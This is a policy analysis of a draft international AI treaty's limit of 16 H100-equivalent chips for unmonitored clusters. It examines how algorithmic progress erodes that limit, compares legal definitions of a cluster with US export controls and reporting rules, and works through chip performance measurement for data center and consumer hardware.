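A commenter on MIRI's announcement of the draft also used the length of the ban as the relevant time but concluded that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. The commenter wrote that the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and calculated that 16 H100s would take 1,981 years to match them, much longer than any likely ban. The commenter thought it would be enough to keep unmonitored clusters from matching those runs for about 50 years. With an allowance for algorithms ten times as efficient as today's, that gave a limit of about 64 H100s.

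Three assumptions explain why the commenter arrived at 64 chips and MIRI at 16. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by ten for better algorithms leaves 5 × 10²⁵, which is 50 times MIRI's ceiling. The commenter allowed 50 years of training, 25 times as long as MIRI's two. The commenter also assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which halves each chip's speed and so doubles the number needed. Multiplying 16 by 50, dividing by 25 and doubling gives 64.

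MIRI replied that most of the disagreement came from the cap. It also recommended calculating with 8-bit speeds, which alone reduces the commenter's answer to 32. For the cap, MIRI referred the commenter to its explanation of the thresholds, which argues that the best existing models may already be close to dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotal evidence suggested that AI was speeding up AI research inside those companies. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

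The absence of a catastrophe is good evidence about existing models as people use them now, but much weaker evidence about what someone could build with the same computation and decades of better methods. The commenter's allowance for those methods is the weakest part of the argument. Even if software improved by only 50 percent a year, as Rahman assumes under a treaty, a tenfold gain would take less than six years. Another reader objected that algorithms had improved more than tenfold over the past 50 years.

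But the objection does show that the case for 16 chips depends heavily on the cap. Someone who thinks a model as capable as today's best would be safe in anyone's hands has no reason to accept a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and without that cap the formula no longer gives 16. The cap is also hard to reconcile with a limit of 64 chips, which would reach it in six months at MIRI's assumed speed.

### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

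As algorithms improve, a limit on chips gives the same protection only if it falls as fast as the computation needed for a given level of ability. Epoch AI's central estimate is that this computation falls threefold every year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. MIRI wrote that more recent data seemed to show a much faster rate than threefold, but didn't give a figure. Rahman's 50 percent a year is a guess about progress under a treaty that restricts research. The table shows what each rate would do to a limit that starts at 16 H100s.

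| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time until the limit is one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman, under a treaty) | 10.7 | 7.1 | 6.8 years |
| 2-fold (low end, Epoch AI) | 8 | 4 | 4 years |
| 3-fold (central figure, Epoch AI) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold (high end, Epoch AI) | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 years |

At any of these rates, a fixed limit would eventually stop giving the intended protection. It might last several years at 1.5-fold, but it would need revising almost at once at 6-fold.

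Some of the erosion happens before any treaty begins. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the 16 chips proposed in November 2025 could by October 2026 do the work of about 44 chips running the earlier algorithms. The safety margin in MIRI's cap allows for some delay, but each year without an agreement uses up more of it.

Faster progress in software also shortens the longest worthwhile run, T. By itself, this would justify a higher limit than a long T would allow, but the limit would soon have to fall as training needs less computation. With progress at its present speed, a government might take T as 4.5 months and allow 85 chips. If the computation needed then fell threefold each year, the limit would have to drop to 16 chips within about 18 months and keep falling.

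Progress also comes in jumps that these yearly figures don't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After another advance of that size, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about two to have the same effect. They worry more about such jumps than about steady improvement because a jump could come with little warning.

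The draft therefore lets officials change the number without rewriting the treaty. Its technical body may test the models that developers train in declared facilities to find out how much ability a given amount of computation now produces. It can also look for better ways of using old models, such as new prompting methods, which need no training. It can then propose a new cluster limit, or use the emergency power described earlier if the advance is sudden.

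Changes to the main text of the treaty need the consensus of its Executive Council, and all the parties meet every three years to review how it is working. Such a review would come too late to keep the limit up to date. Threefold yearly progress compounds to a factor of 27 in three years, so a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to 0.6 to keep up. Halving the limit to eight, the only specific reduction Scher and colleagues suggest, would offset less than eight months of progress at that rate, or about 20 months at Rahman's slower rate.

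The tests may also miss the progress that matters most, which is what a secret group achieves with an algorithm it keeps to itself. Monitored runs are restricted to approved methods, so the resulting models would reflect only improvements in data and in the use of known techniques. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence services to discover secret work. If those sources failed, officials could leave the limit at 16, believing that algorithms had hardly changed.

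## Defining a cluster in law

Nobody can apply a limit of 16 chips until the law defines which chips to count together. Most AI chips are in machines with some connection to the internet, so in a loose sense they already form one network. A useful definition has to identify the chips that could train a model together and rely on facts that an inspector can check.

### The MIRI definition

Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

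- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between separate servers, meaning the rate at which they can pass data to one another, adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- They "are networked to perform workloads together".

Read literally, the opening words "any set of AI chips" cover too much. They would include a company's chips in five cities even if nothing connected them, and the three conditions would then be pointless. The draft also allows small, unlinked stocks to go undeclared, which makes sense only if distance and connection matter. A final text could remove the doubt by dropping the opening words.

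Co-location is the easiest condition to check. An inspector can count the chips in a building without tracing cables or reading software, and an owner gains nothing by disconnecting the servers before the visit. But the draft leaves unclear whether "co-located" means in the same room, building or site. It also doesn't matter who owns the chips. Two firms with ten H100s each in the same commercial data center would together have a covered cluster, even though they couldn't use each other's chips and might not know about them. The draft's definition of AI chips also includes GPUs and other hardware that could be repurposed for AI. By MIRI's comparison of an H100 with consumer hardware, an office block with 160 ordinary PCs might qualify.

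The bandwidth condition covers separate buildings with a fast line between them. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so the condition should not affect households. But the draft adds up the bandwidth between all the servers. Four sites with a 5 Gbit/s line between each pair have six lines and a total of 30 Gbit/s, which is over the limit even though each line has only a fifth of the permitted speed. The draft also does not specify whether the public internet counts or only dedicated lines do. If the internet counts, any two data centers with good connections might meet the condition, even if their owners have never dealt with each other.

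Slower links can still be enough for training. A model with 70 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, is 140 gigabytes and would take about 45 seconds to send over a 25 Gbit/s line. That delay would severely slow training if the sites exchanged updates at every step, but would use little more than 1 percent of their time if they exchanged them once an hour.

The condition about working together covers this kind of training because it sets no minimum connection speed or maximum distance between sites. Ten sites with 16 H100s each that train one model over ordinary internet lines are a single covered cluster of 160 chips. Joint training by small undeclared sites is therefore already unlawful under the draft, and the remaining difficulty is detecting it. Each site looks lawful by itself, so inspectors would need to see its network traffic or software, or hear from someone involved, to learn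 that it works with nine others.

This condition also depends on what the owners do, so the same chips can become a covered cluster when a job starts and stop being one when it ends. The word "workloads" is not limited to AI, so two animation studios that shared their GPUs to render a film would have to move them into a declared facility if the total exceeded 16 H100-equivalents. Sites that exchanged updates by couriering hard drives would arguably not be "networked", but the training cap would still apply to their whole run.

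### The American reporting rules

Executive Order 14110 required owners to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data center, were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C count together even without a direct link.

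A cluster had to meet all of the order's conditions to be covered, whereas it needs to meet only one of MIRI's. Owners could therefore avoid the order by making sure a cluster failed any one condition. A company could divide its chips between two neighboring data centers, or leave a slow link between two halves of the same one. These loopholes probably did little harm in a reporting rule, because a company that crippled its own network to avoid a report would lose far more than it saved. Somebody hiding an illegal training run has a much stronger reason to accept a slow link.

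The order was also vague about speed. It counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how many bits each number should have. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 50,500 in 8-bit. It would need about 25,000 at the higher 8-bit speed that Nvidia advertises for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date.

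The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs American export controls, proposed new wording in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but excluded sparse calculations, and it counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It still did not specify the number of bits. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center.

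Dropping the single-site requirement would have extended the definition to a company that joined several buildings with fast fiber, but tripling the minimum speed excluded clusters with links between 100 and 300 Gbit/s. The regulation also kept the phrase "data center networking", although the bureau's summary of the definition said only "networking". A company with chips in two cities could have argued that a long-distance line was not data center networking.

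Owners would have had to notify the bureau every quarter about clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months. After a company's last reportable activity, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that they would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. A rule with a cluster threshold as low as MIRI's would apply to far more owners, many of whom would not have lawyers able to interpret the term "transitively connected".

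The bureau had not finalized the proposal by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal two months later.

### Nvidia's slower-linked chips

The United States had already tried a definition based on connection speed in its chip export controls. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began requiring a license to sell advanced chips to China. A chip needed a license only if it reached a minimum processing performance, for example 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and had a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting ordinary memory. That rate is 4,800 Gbit/s,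 192 times the figure in the MIRI draft, but the two are not directly comparable because the export rule measured all the connections of one chip and MIRI measures the links between servers.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The company responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that did AI arithmetic about as fast but had slower links. Their transfer rate fell below the threshold, so Nvidia could sell them without a license.

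The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later. It wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily reported. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with tests of total performance and performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its area. An administration official described the result as a "bright line" that a chip crosses if it exceeds either limit. Another official said the density test was meant to stop buyers from stringing smaller chips together to get similar performance.

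The episode suggests that connection speed should not be a necessary condition in a cluster limit either. By slowing a link, Nvidia had a chip it could sell again within months, and the chip was still useful for training. Yet Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed five days after the revised export rule was published, again made a fast network a necessary condition. The MIRI definition avoids this mistake by counting chips with slow links if they are in the same place or work together.

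The abandoned 2022 text of the export rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated transfer rate. That phrase is worth keeping, because Nvidia could not have escaped the rule with a software setting that a buyer might later reverse. The MIRI draft refers only to the bandwidth that chips "have", so an owner with a 100 Gbit/s line between two buildings could set it to 24 Gbit/s, pass an inspection, and restore the full speed the same day. Wording like the export rule's would count the line at 100 Gbit/s.

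### Splitting and moving chips

Owners can also get below a limit by rearranging their chips. Under the MIRI draft, chips outside declared facilities must not be "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring", and governments must not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the duty to declare clusters or to make a covered set fall outside the definition.

When the agreement came into force, a company with 48 H100s in one building might try disaggregation by sending 16 to each of three unconnected buildings. Each group would be within the limit, but the company would have moved the chips for a forbidden purpose. Rotation works when inspectors cannot visit every site at once. If an owner has 16 chips at each of two sites and drives one group to the other site between visits, the inspectors may never see more than 16 in one place.

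Reassigning chips would matter less under MIRI's definition than under a limit on ownership. The draft counts chips in the same place together, whoever owns them, so an owner who transferred half the chips in a room to a subsidiary would not change the count. The clause could still apply to someone who claimed that a group of servers had stopped working together and now served separate projects.

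Whether breaking up a cluster violates the disaggregation clause depends on the owner's purpose, as with rules in other fields against splitting transactions to stay below a threshold. A university might send one of its three servers to a hospital whose doctors needed it, or a bankrupt company's chips might go to a dozen buyers. Either would break up a covered cluster without any intent to evade the rules. Evasion could be hard to prove when an owner has a plausible reason for the split. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring 14 days' notice and official approval before chips are transferred, so an owner would have to give the reason in advance. Because the draft's prohibitions are addressed to governments, each country would also need to write its own offense for companies and individuals.

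The draft has a larger gap for people who never had a covered cluster. Someone who buys 16 H100s for each of ten cities and leaves them there has neither disaggregated a cluster nor rotated chips between sites. This is lawful until the owner links the sites or misuses the chips. Another clause bars governments from keeping AI chips in so many places that nobody can monitor them all, and it lets the technical body demand further consolidation. The draft does not specify how many places are too many.

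Private citizens could build an unmonitored cluster out of loose chips, as the notes to the online treaty from If Anyone Builds It acknowledge, but the authorities might notice the purchases. The notes call for a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but not for registration of every chip and sale. MIRI expects few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have cataloged the large clusters, and it counts on whistleblowers to report new ones. Registration would give much better evidence that someone was gradually accumulating chips, but it would require keeping records on many people who own only a chip or two.

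Even an accurate count can go out of date. A commenter on the 2022 export rule warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that a Chinese computer too small to count as a supercomputer could be quietly enlarged later with parts from other suppliers. A buyer's statement at the time of sale would then give little assurance about the computer's later size. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s raises the same worry, because one more chip would take it over the limit.

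### Owners, lessees and cloud customers

None of MIRI's three conditions concerns ownership, so a government adopting the definition would have to decide who is responsible for a cluster. In a shared building, the responsible party could be the landlord, each chip owner, or the company that runs the servers. The landlord knows who rents space and how much electricity they use but may not know what is inside their machines, and each owner knows only about its own chips.

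Counting chips by owner would avoid treating two unrelated firms in a shared data center as one cluster. But it would need a rule for related companies, since a business could otherwise stay under the limit by forming ten subsidiaries with 16 chips each. An ownership limit would also catch a finance company that leased ten chips to each of 100 clinics, even though the 1,000 chips had never worked together. The law could instead count leased chips toward the lessee's total, since the lessee controls their use, and require the finance company only to keep records.

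The two American texts covered more than owners. The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report it, and the 2024 proposal covered anyone "coming into possession" of one. A company that leases servers and keeps them in its own building presumably possesses them. A cloud customer is harder to classify, because the customer decides what the chips do while the provider houses them. Neither text specifies whether renting a cluster for a month counts as possession.

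The order separately directed the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, including those who came through foreign resellers. Until the department chose other criteria, a model counted as large only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's definition, which required a single data center. A foreign customer who split the training between two cloud companies could therefore have fallen outside the reporting rule, even if the total was well over 10²⁶ operations.

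Under the MIRI draft, big cloud companies would operate declared facilities, and inspectors would monitor how customers used the chips there. An owner whose small cluster was over the limit might have to move it into such a facility, but could keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be very burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips remotely.

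A cluster limit is hardest to enforce at small cloud companies. A customer could rent 12 H100s from each of ten providers, with each rental below the limit, and train one model on all of them. The 120 chips are a covered cluster because they work together, but each provider can see only its own 12 and may not know that other providers are involved. A law could hold the customer responsible, since only the customer knows the whole arrangement. To find such customers, the authorities would need providers to check identities and share rental records, which means collecting information from companies the limit was supposed to exempt.

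### Four test cases

The speed threshold in the order and the 2024 proposal was far too high to cover small clusters. To compare the wording alone, the table applies each definition with the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The last column counts everything that one person or organization owns.

| Case | MIRI draft | 2023 order | 2024 proposal | Count by owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rack with 72 fast-linked chips | Covered | Covered if the rack is in a data center | Covered | Covered |
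| Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, not linked to each other | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if all three have the same owner |
| Two labs on one campus, in separate buildings, with 16 H100s each | Depends on the meaning of "co-located" and on the campus network | Not covered | Covered if the network is faster than 300 Gbit/s | Covered if the university owns both sets |
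| One owner with 16 H100s in each of two cities | Covered if the link is faster than 25 Gbit/s or the chips work together | Not covered | Covered if the link is faster than 300 Gbit/s and counts as data center networking | Covered |

A rack is easy to classify. Scher and colleagues name Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 as an example of a covered cluster, and it would be four and a half times the limit even if each of its chips were no faster than an H100. The wording of the definition matters more for another of their examples, three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. An owner could connect the servers in an afternoon, so a definition that covered them only once they were connected would leave inspectors very little time.

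The two labs are the hardest to classify. They may have different directors, grants and research subjects, and share only the university's network. If that network carries more than 25 Gbit/s between them, they form a covered cluster even if they have never exchanged a file. If it is slower, their status depends on whether a campus counts as one location. A definition limited to a single building would let an organization keep 16 H100s in each of its buildings. Under a definition that covered the whole campus, the second lab to buy its servers would put the first in breach, so the university would need a central record of its chips to know whether it was complying.

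In the two-city example, counting the chips is not enough to tell whether the owner has broken the rules. The MIRI draft allows the two sets if the owner bought them separately, uses them separately and has no fast line between them. It forbids them if all 32 chips used to be in one building and the owner moved half of them to escape monitoring. An allowed arrangement also becomes unlawful when the owner starts a job that uses both sites. Inspectors would find 16 chips in each city in all three cases, and would need purchase records, transport records or network logs to tell the cases apart.

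## Measuring chips, and consumer hardware that nears the limit

Chips differ so much in speed that a limit of 16 chips means little without a common unit. The MIRI draft uses the H100-equivalent, which it calculates with a method taken from American export controls. The method works well for data center chips but is less reliable for gaming cards and desktop machines. These also get faster with each generation, so it takes fewer of them to reach a fixed limit.

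### Total Processing Performance

Total Processing Performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Scher and colleagues give the formula as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in multiplying matrices. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. An H100 does 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion FLOP/s, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. The TPP of 16 H100s is 253,440.

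The draft also expresses the limit as 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, the combined speed of 16 chips at 990 trillion FLOP/s each. One of these chips also has a TPP of 15,840, but only because TPP multiplies the chip's speed in trillions by the bit length, which happens to be 16 as well. Anyone copying the number into a law should check which of the two quantities it refers to.

With 8-bit numbers, an H100 does 1,980 trillion operations per second, and 1,980 × 8 is again 15,840. Halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so the product stays the same. A seller can't make the chip look slower by quoting its speed in a different format. The measure also works across manufacturers. Google specifies 918 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for its TPU v6e, which gives a TPP of 14,688, or 0.93 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 18 would exceed the limit.

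Some chips have a different TPP in each number format. If a chip is three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, its TPP is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits. The MIRI draft does not specify which figure to use. Using the highest would stop manufacturers from choosing the figure that suits them, but it would overstate the training capacity of a chip whose 4-bit arithmetic is useful for inference but too imprecise for most training.

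The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted TPP in 2023 after companies complained about its predecessor, which multiplied bit length by "operations" without defining an operation. The export thresholds apply to single chips, but adding up TPP is already routine. CustomsMobile, a website that reposts American trade regulations, carries an instruction for exporters to add up the TPP of every chip in an item. The export rule also has a separate density test, which covers some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, a tenth of an H100's. A cluster limit based on total TPP does not need this test, because small chips count toward the total anyway.

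### Gaming cards and desktop machines

Manufacturers' headline figures are a poor guide to TPP. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, released in January 2025, equals 0.42 H100s by TPP, but its advertised speed of 3,352 trillion operations per second makes it look more than three times as fast as an H100. The advertised speed is for sparse calculations on 4-bit numbers. Ordinary 4-bit calculations run at half that speed, 1,676 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704.

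The table applies the same conversion to other machines, using their manufacturers' specifications. The last column shows how many of each machine would exceed the limit if they were all in one place.

| Machine | Operations per second, in trillions | TPP | H100-equivalents | Number over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 console | 10.28 (32-bit) | 329 | 0.02 | 771 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer | 500 (4-bit) | 2,000 | 0.13 | 127 |
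| RTX 4090 gaming card, 2022 | 330.3 (16-bit) | 5,285 | 0.33 | 48 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card, 2025 | 1,676 (4-bit) | 6,704 | 0.42 | 38 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell workstation card | 2,000 (4-bit) | 8,000 | 0.51 | 32 |
| Nvidia DGX Station, a deskside AI computer | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 3.8 | 5 |

A household is unlikely to have 38 of the best gaming cards, but a gaming café or esports arena might, and it would then have a covered cluster under the MIRI draft. An animation studio with eight machines, each holding four workstation cards, would also be over the limit.

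The DGX Station is a professional machine that stands beside a desk. Five of them exceed the limit, but that count depends on the number format used to calculate TPP. At the machine's 8-bit speed of about 5,000 trillion operations per second, its TPP is 40,000 and the limit allows six.

### What the measure leaves out

Two clusters with the same TPP can differ greatly in how fast they train. By TPP, 38 RTX 5090s are slightly more powerful than 16 H100s, and they have nearly as much memory in total (1,216 gigabytes against 1,280). But each gaming card has only 32 gigabytes, compared with 80 on an H100, so a large model must be spread over more cards, which must exchange more data over slower links. An RTX 5090 can pass at most 128 gigabytes per second to and from the rest of its computer, while an H100's direct links to other H100s carry 900.

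TPP also doesn't account for a restriction built into gaming cards. Multiplying matrices involves adding thousands of products, and developers usually store the running total in 32 bits during training to keep rounding errors from accumulating. An H100 does this at full speed, but an RTX 5090 runs at half speed. In ordinary training, 38 of the cards could therefore do no more arithmetic than about eight H100s, even before counting the time some sit idle because of slow links.

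A limit based on TPP treats gaming cards as at least twice as useful for training as they are. This errs on the side of safety, but it burdens owners more than the risk from their hardware warrants. A law could count gaming cards at half their TPP, but it would need a way to update that discount, because a manufacturer could remove the restriction from its next generation of cards, or owners might learn to train well with running totals stored in fewer bits.

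Utilization is also missing, but for a better reason. It depends on the owner's software and skill as much as on the chip, so an inspector could not determine it by examining the hardware. An inspector could check the theoretical maximum more easily, and there would be less room to dispute it.

### When a few home computers would reach the limit

If chips keep improving, the number of cards needed will fall from 38 to 20, then to ten, and eventually to one. Sevilla and colleagues used a hardware rate of 0.281 a year, which corresponds to a 32 percent annual improvement in computation per dollar. Rahman's figure is 37 percent. Both are for a fixed amount of money, so they apply to a gaming card if its price stays the same. The calculation starts from the RTX 5090 in January 2025 and assumes that each home computer has one such card.

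| Yearly improvement | One card equals one H100 | Four cards reach the limit | One card reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (RTX 4090 to RTX 5090) | 2033 | 2046 | 2059 |
| 32% (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2028 | 2033 | 2038 |
| 37% (Rahman) | 2027 | 2032 | 2036 |

The first row comes from the cards themselves. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card rose by 27 percent in the 27 months between the two releases, or about 11 percent a year. Its launch price rose from $1,599 to $1,999, so a dollar bought almost the same TPP in 2025 as in 2022. Two cards are too few to establish a trend, and the next generation could bring a large jump. But the published rates cover several kinds of hardware, and gaming cards could improve much more slowly, particularly if manufacturers reserve their best components for data centers.

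These dates assume the limit stays at 16 H100-equivalents. If officials instead cut it by a third each year to offset better algorithms, and the performance of single cards grew by 32 percent a year, one card would reach the limit around 2030. Scher and colleagues doubt authorities could monitor consumer computers at all and think doing so would be morally undesirable. If their draft stopped progress in AI hardware, as they intend, ordinary computers might never reach the limit.

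### The RTX 4090

A gaming card has already crossed a US legal threshold for AI chips. The October 2023 export rule required a license to send chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 to China and many other countries. Nvidia (2023) said in a regulatory filing that the rule covered the RTX 4090 as well as the company's data center chips. The rule also covered any system containing a covered chip, including gaming PCs with an RTX 4090.

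The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted chips that were not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP was below 4,800. The bureau said this was meant to keep the rule from gradually covering more consumer chips as they improved. But the RTX 4090, then the fastest gaming card on sale, has a TPP of 5,285, so the rule covered it from the start.

For consumer chips above the threshold, the bureau created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter could ship these chips to China without a license if it notified the bureau before the first shipment and officials raised no objection within 25 days. The exception did not cover sales to military users or data center chips above 4,800, so the government treated equally fast chips differently depending on whether they were labeled as consumer or data center products.

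The distinction mattered again within a week, when the government told Nvidia that the controls would take effect immediately, instead of in November, for above-threshold chips designed or marketed for data centers. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the A100 and H100 among the affected products, but not the RTX 4090. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added another exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, for transactions that need no advance notice, including transfers within China.

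Nvidia also adjusted its products for China, selling a slower version of the card there, the RTX 4090 D, and later an RTX 5090 D advertised at 2,375 trillion operations per second. By the same conversion used for the other cards, the RTX 5090 D has a TPP of 4,750, which is 50 below the threshold.

A cluster limit would be more lenient than the export rule toward someone with one fast card. A card with a TPP of 4,800 counts as 0.30 H100-equivalents, so the MIRI draft would let an owner keep 52 of them at one site. Manufacturers would also gain less from slowing a chip by a few percent, since a buyer could then add only one or two more cards.

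### Supercomputer thresholds

Export officials had the same trouble with supercomputers in the 1990s. They measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and until 1998 their national security controls applied above 260 MTOPS. They then raised the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, and raised it several more times as ordinary machines caught up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) recounts this history and replaced both the measure and the limit. It also records that each time officials raised the main limit, they forgot to update a separate 500 MTOPS figure in a clause on how to review license applications.

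Faster processors were one problem for export controls, and another was that buyers could link many cheap, widely available processors into a cluster as powerful as a specialized machine. By 2006, Chinese clusters of this kind were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so refusing to export equally fast machines to China achieved little.

The measure made things worse by treating these clusters as equal to vector supercomputers, specialized machines that were better at some military and scientific calculations. It also counted the operations on short numbers that ordinary processors had gained for handling video and sound, which overstated the processors' scientific value by up to a factor of two. TPP overstates an RTX 5090's training speed by about the same factor.

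Officials considered counting processors, or adding memory or connection speed to the formula, but the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected such alternatives because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Its new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counted only 64-bit arithmetic and multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, meaning 0.75 trillion operations per second after this adjustment. A cluster of non-vector processors could therefore reach 2.5 trillion FLOP/s before it needed a license. One H100 now does about 34 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, over 13 times as much.

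The limit kept rising. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a commenter on the 2022 chip controls gave it as 29 weighted teraflops and said it would soon be 70. An increase from 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops over about 17 years averages roughly 30 percent a year, close to the rate of hardware improvement that Sevilla and colleagues found.

The supercomputer limit could rise this way because its main purpose was to deny other countries machines that they could not get elsewhere. Once they could build equivalent machines themselves, the government lost little by relaxing the limit. With a cluster limit based on a training cap, however, every increase lets a violator finish sooner, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires the same amount of computation whether the chips are rare or common.

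### Fixed, rising and indexed limits

**A fixed number** keeps that protection. Under the assumptions MIRI uses, 253,440 TPP will always take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever kind of chip supplies it. But if gaming PCs improve by 32 percent a year, the rule would apply to a house with four good ones by 2033. A government would then have to enforce the rule against people who had no idea they owned a covered cluster, or stop enforcing it against consumers and leave a gap of unknown size.

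A law could instead schedule increases in the limit in advance. If the limit rose by 32 percent a year from 2025, it would be about 151 H100-equivalents in 2033. Exceeding it would still take 38 of the best gaming cards, if they had improved as expected, but a cluster at the limit would reach the training cap in 77 days instead of two years. A schedule also relies on a forecast, and a wrong forecast can greatly weaken the rule. If gaming cards improved by only 11 percent a year, a limit of 37 H100-equivalents would be enough to exempt the same owners in 2033, and the scheduled limit would be 114 higher than necessary.

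An index avoids that error by following actual products. The law could, for example, define the limit as 38 times the TPP of the fastest consumer card on sale. The 2006 reform is a partial precedent. The countries that coordinate these export controls set a lower threshold for computer software and technology at 0.04 weighted teraflops, after consulting chipmakers' projections of what they would be producing by the end of 2007. One of the chips the countries had in mind would have scored 0.0384.

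The weakness of an index is that a manufacturer could raise the limit for everybody by releasing one extremely fast card and calling it a gaming product. Officials could guard against this by counting only cards below a certain price that had already sold in large numbers, or by averaging several cards. They could also cap the limit at a level where an illegal training run would still take more than, for example, a year. Under MIRI's assumptions, that cap would be 32 H100-equivalents. If gaming cards improved by 32 percent a year, the index would reach the cap in about two and a half years, and the limit would then be fixed again.

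**An exemption by product type** would keep the limit unchanged but not count consumer hardware toward it. The export rules make several similar distinctions. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it would not treat a network router or a DNA sequencer as a computer even if its chips met the performance threshold. Exempting consumer hardware would fully protect ordinary owners, but someone could fill a warehouse with exempt products. A thousand RTX 5090s would have cost about $2 million at launch. Using 8-bit arithmetic with 32-bit running totals, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP of training in about 55 days at 50 percent utilization, or 110 days at 25 percent.

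The exemption could cover each household's or business's first few consumer cards and count all the cards in any larger collection. That would close most of the gap as long as gaming cards are much less powerful than an H100. It would not help once a few gaming cards could do a prohibited run, because the exempt cards alone would be dangerous.

Astral Codex Ten argues that consumer hardware poses little danger at present, because a project would need roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers and no government could secretly use that many. The argument works for Plan A, which allows much larger training runs than MIRI does. It fails for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the thousand gaming cards in the warehouse would be enough to reach it.

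### Whether AI chips are a separate kind of product

Any exemption works only if officials can tell an AI chip from a consumer one. Critics object that AI chips are only tuned versions of hardware that billions of people already own. Graphics and AI both depend on multiplying matrices, and an RTX 4090 has the same kind of specialized matrix circuits as an H100. Games use the circuits in the RTX 4090 to sharpen images. Critics therefore argue that the law would be regulating ordinary computers, and that even if it called some of them AI chips, it would still have to define which ones.

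The tuning does matter for now, because the larger memory, faster links and full-speed 32-bit accumulation of data center chips make large training runs much cheaper. A legal threshold can also be useful without following a natural boundary, as long as most products are far from it. But manufacturers respond to thresholds, as Nvidia did when it designed the RTX 5090 D to fall just below one. A limit that exempted "gaming" cards would reward the company that sold the best AI chip under that name.

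Scher and colleagues avoid the question by counting total speed, whatever a chip is called. That makes relabeling useless, but it also means no category of computer is permanently exempt from their rule.

Plan A's idea of selling consumer chips that cannot train AI would deliberately create such a category. Designing these chips is difficult because a chip that could not multiply matrices would also be bad at graphics. A chip could instead have less memory, slower links to other chips, or software that detects training and slows it down. Software limits have a poor record. In 2021 Nvidia throttled cryptocurrency mining on a new gaming card to discourage miners from buying it, but within weeks it accidentally removed the restriction in a test version of its driver software.

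## Quantity limits on nuclear material, chemicals and cash

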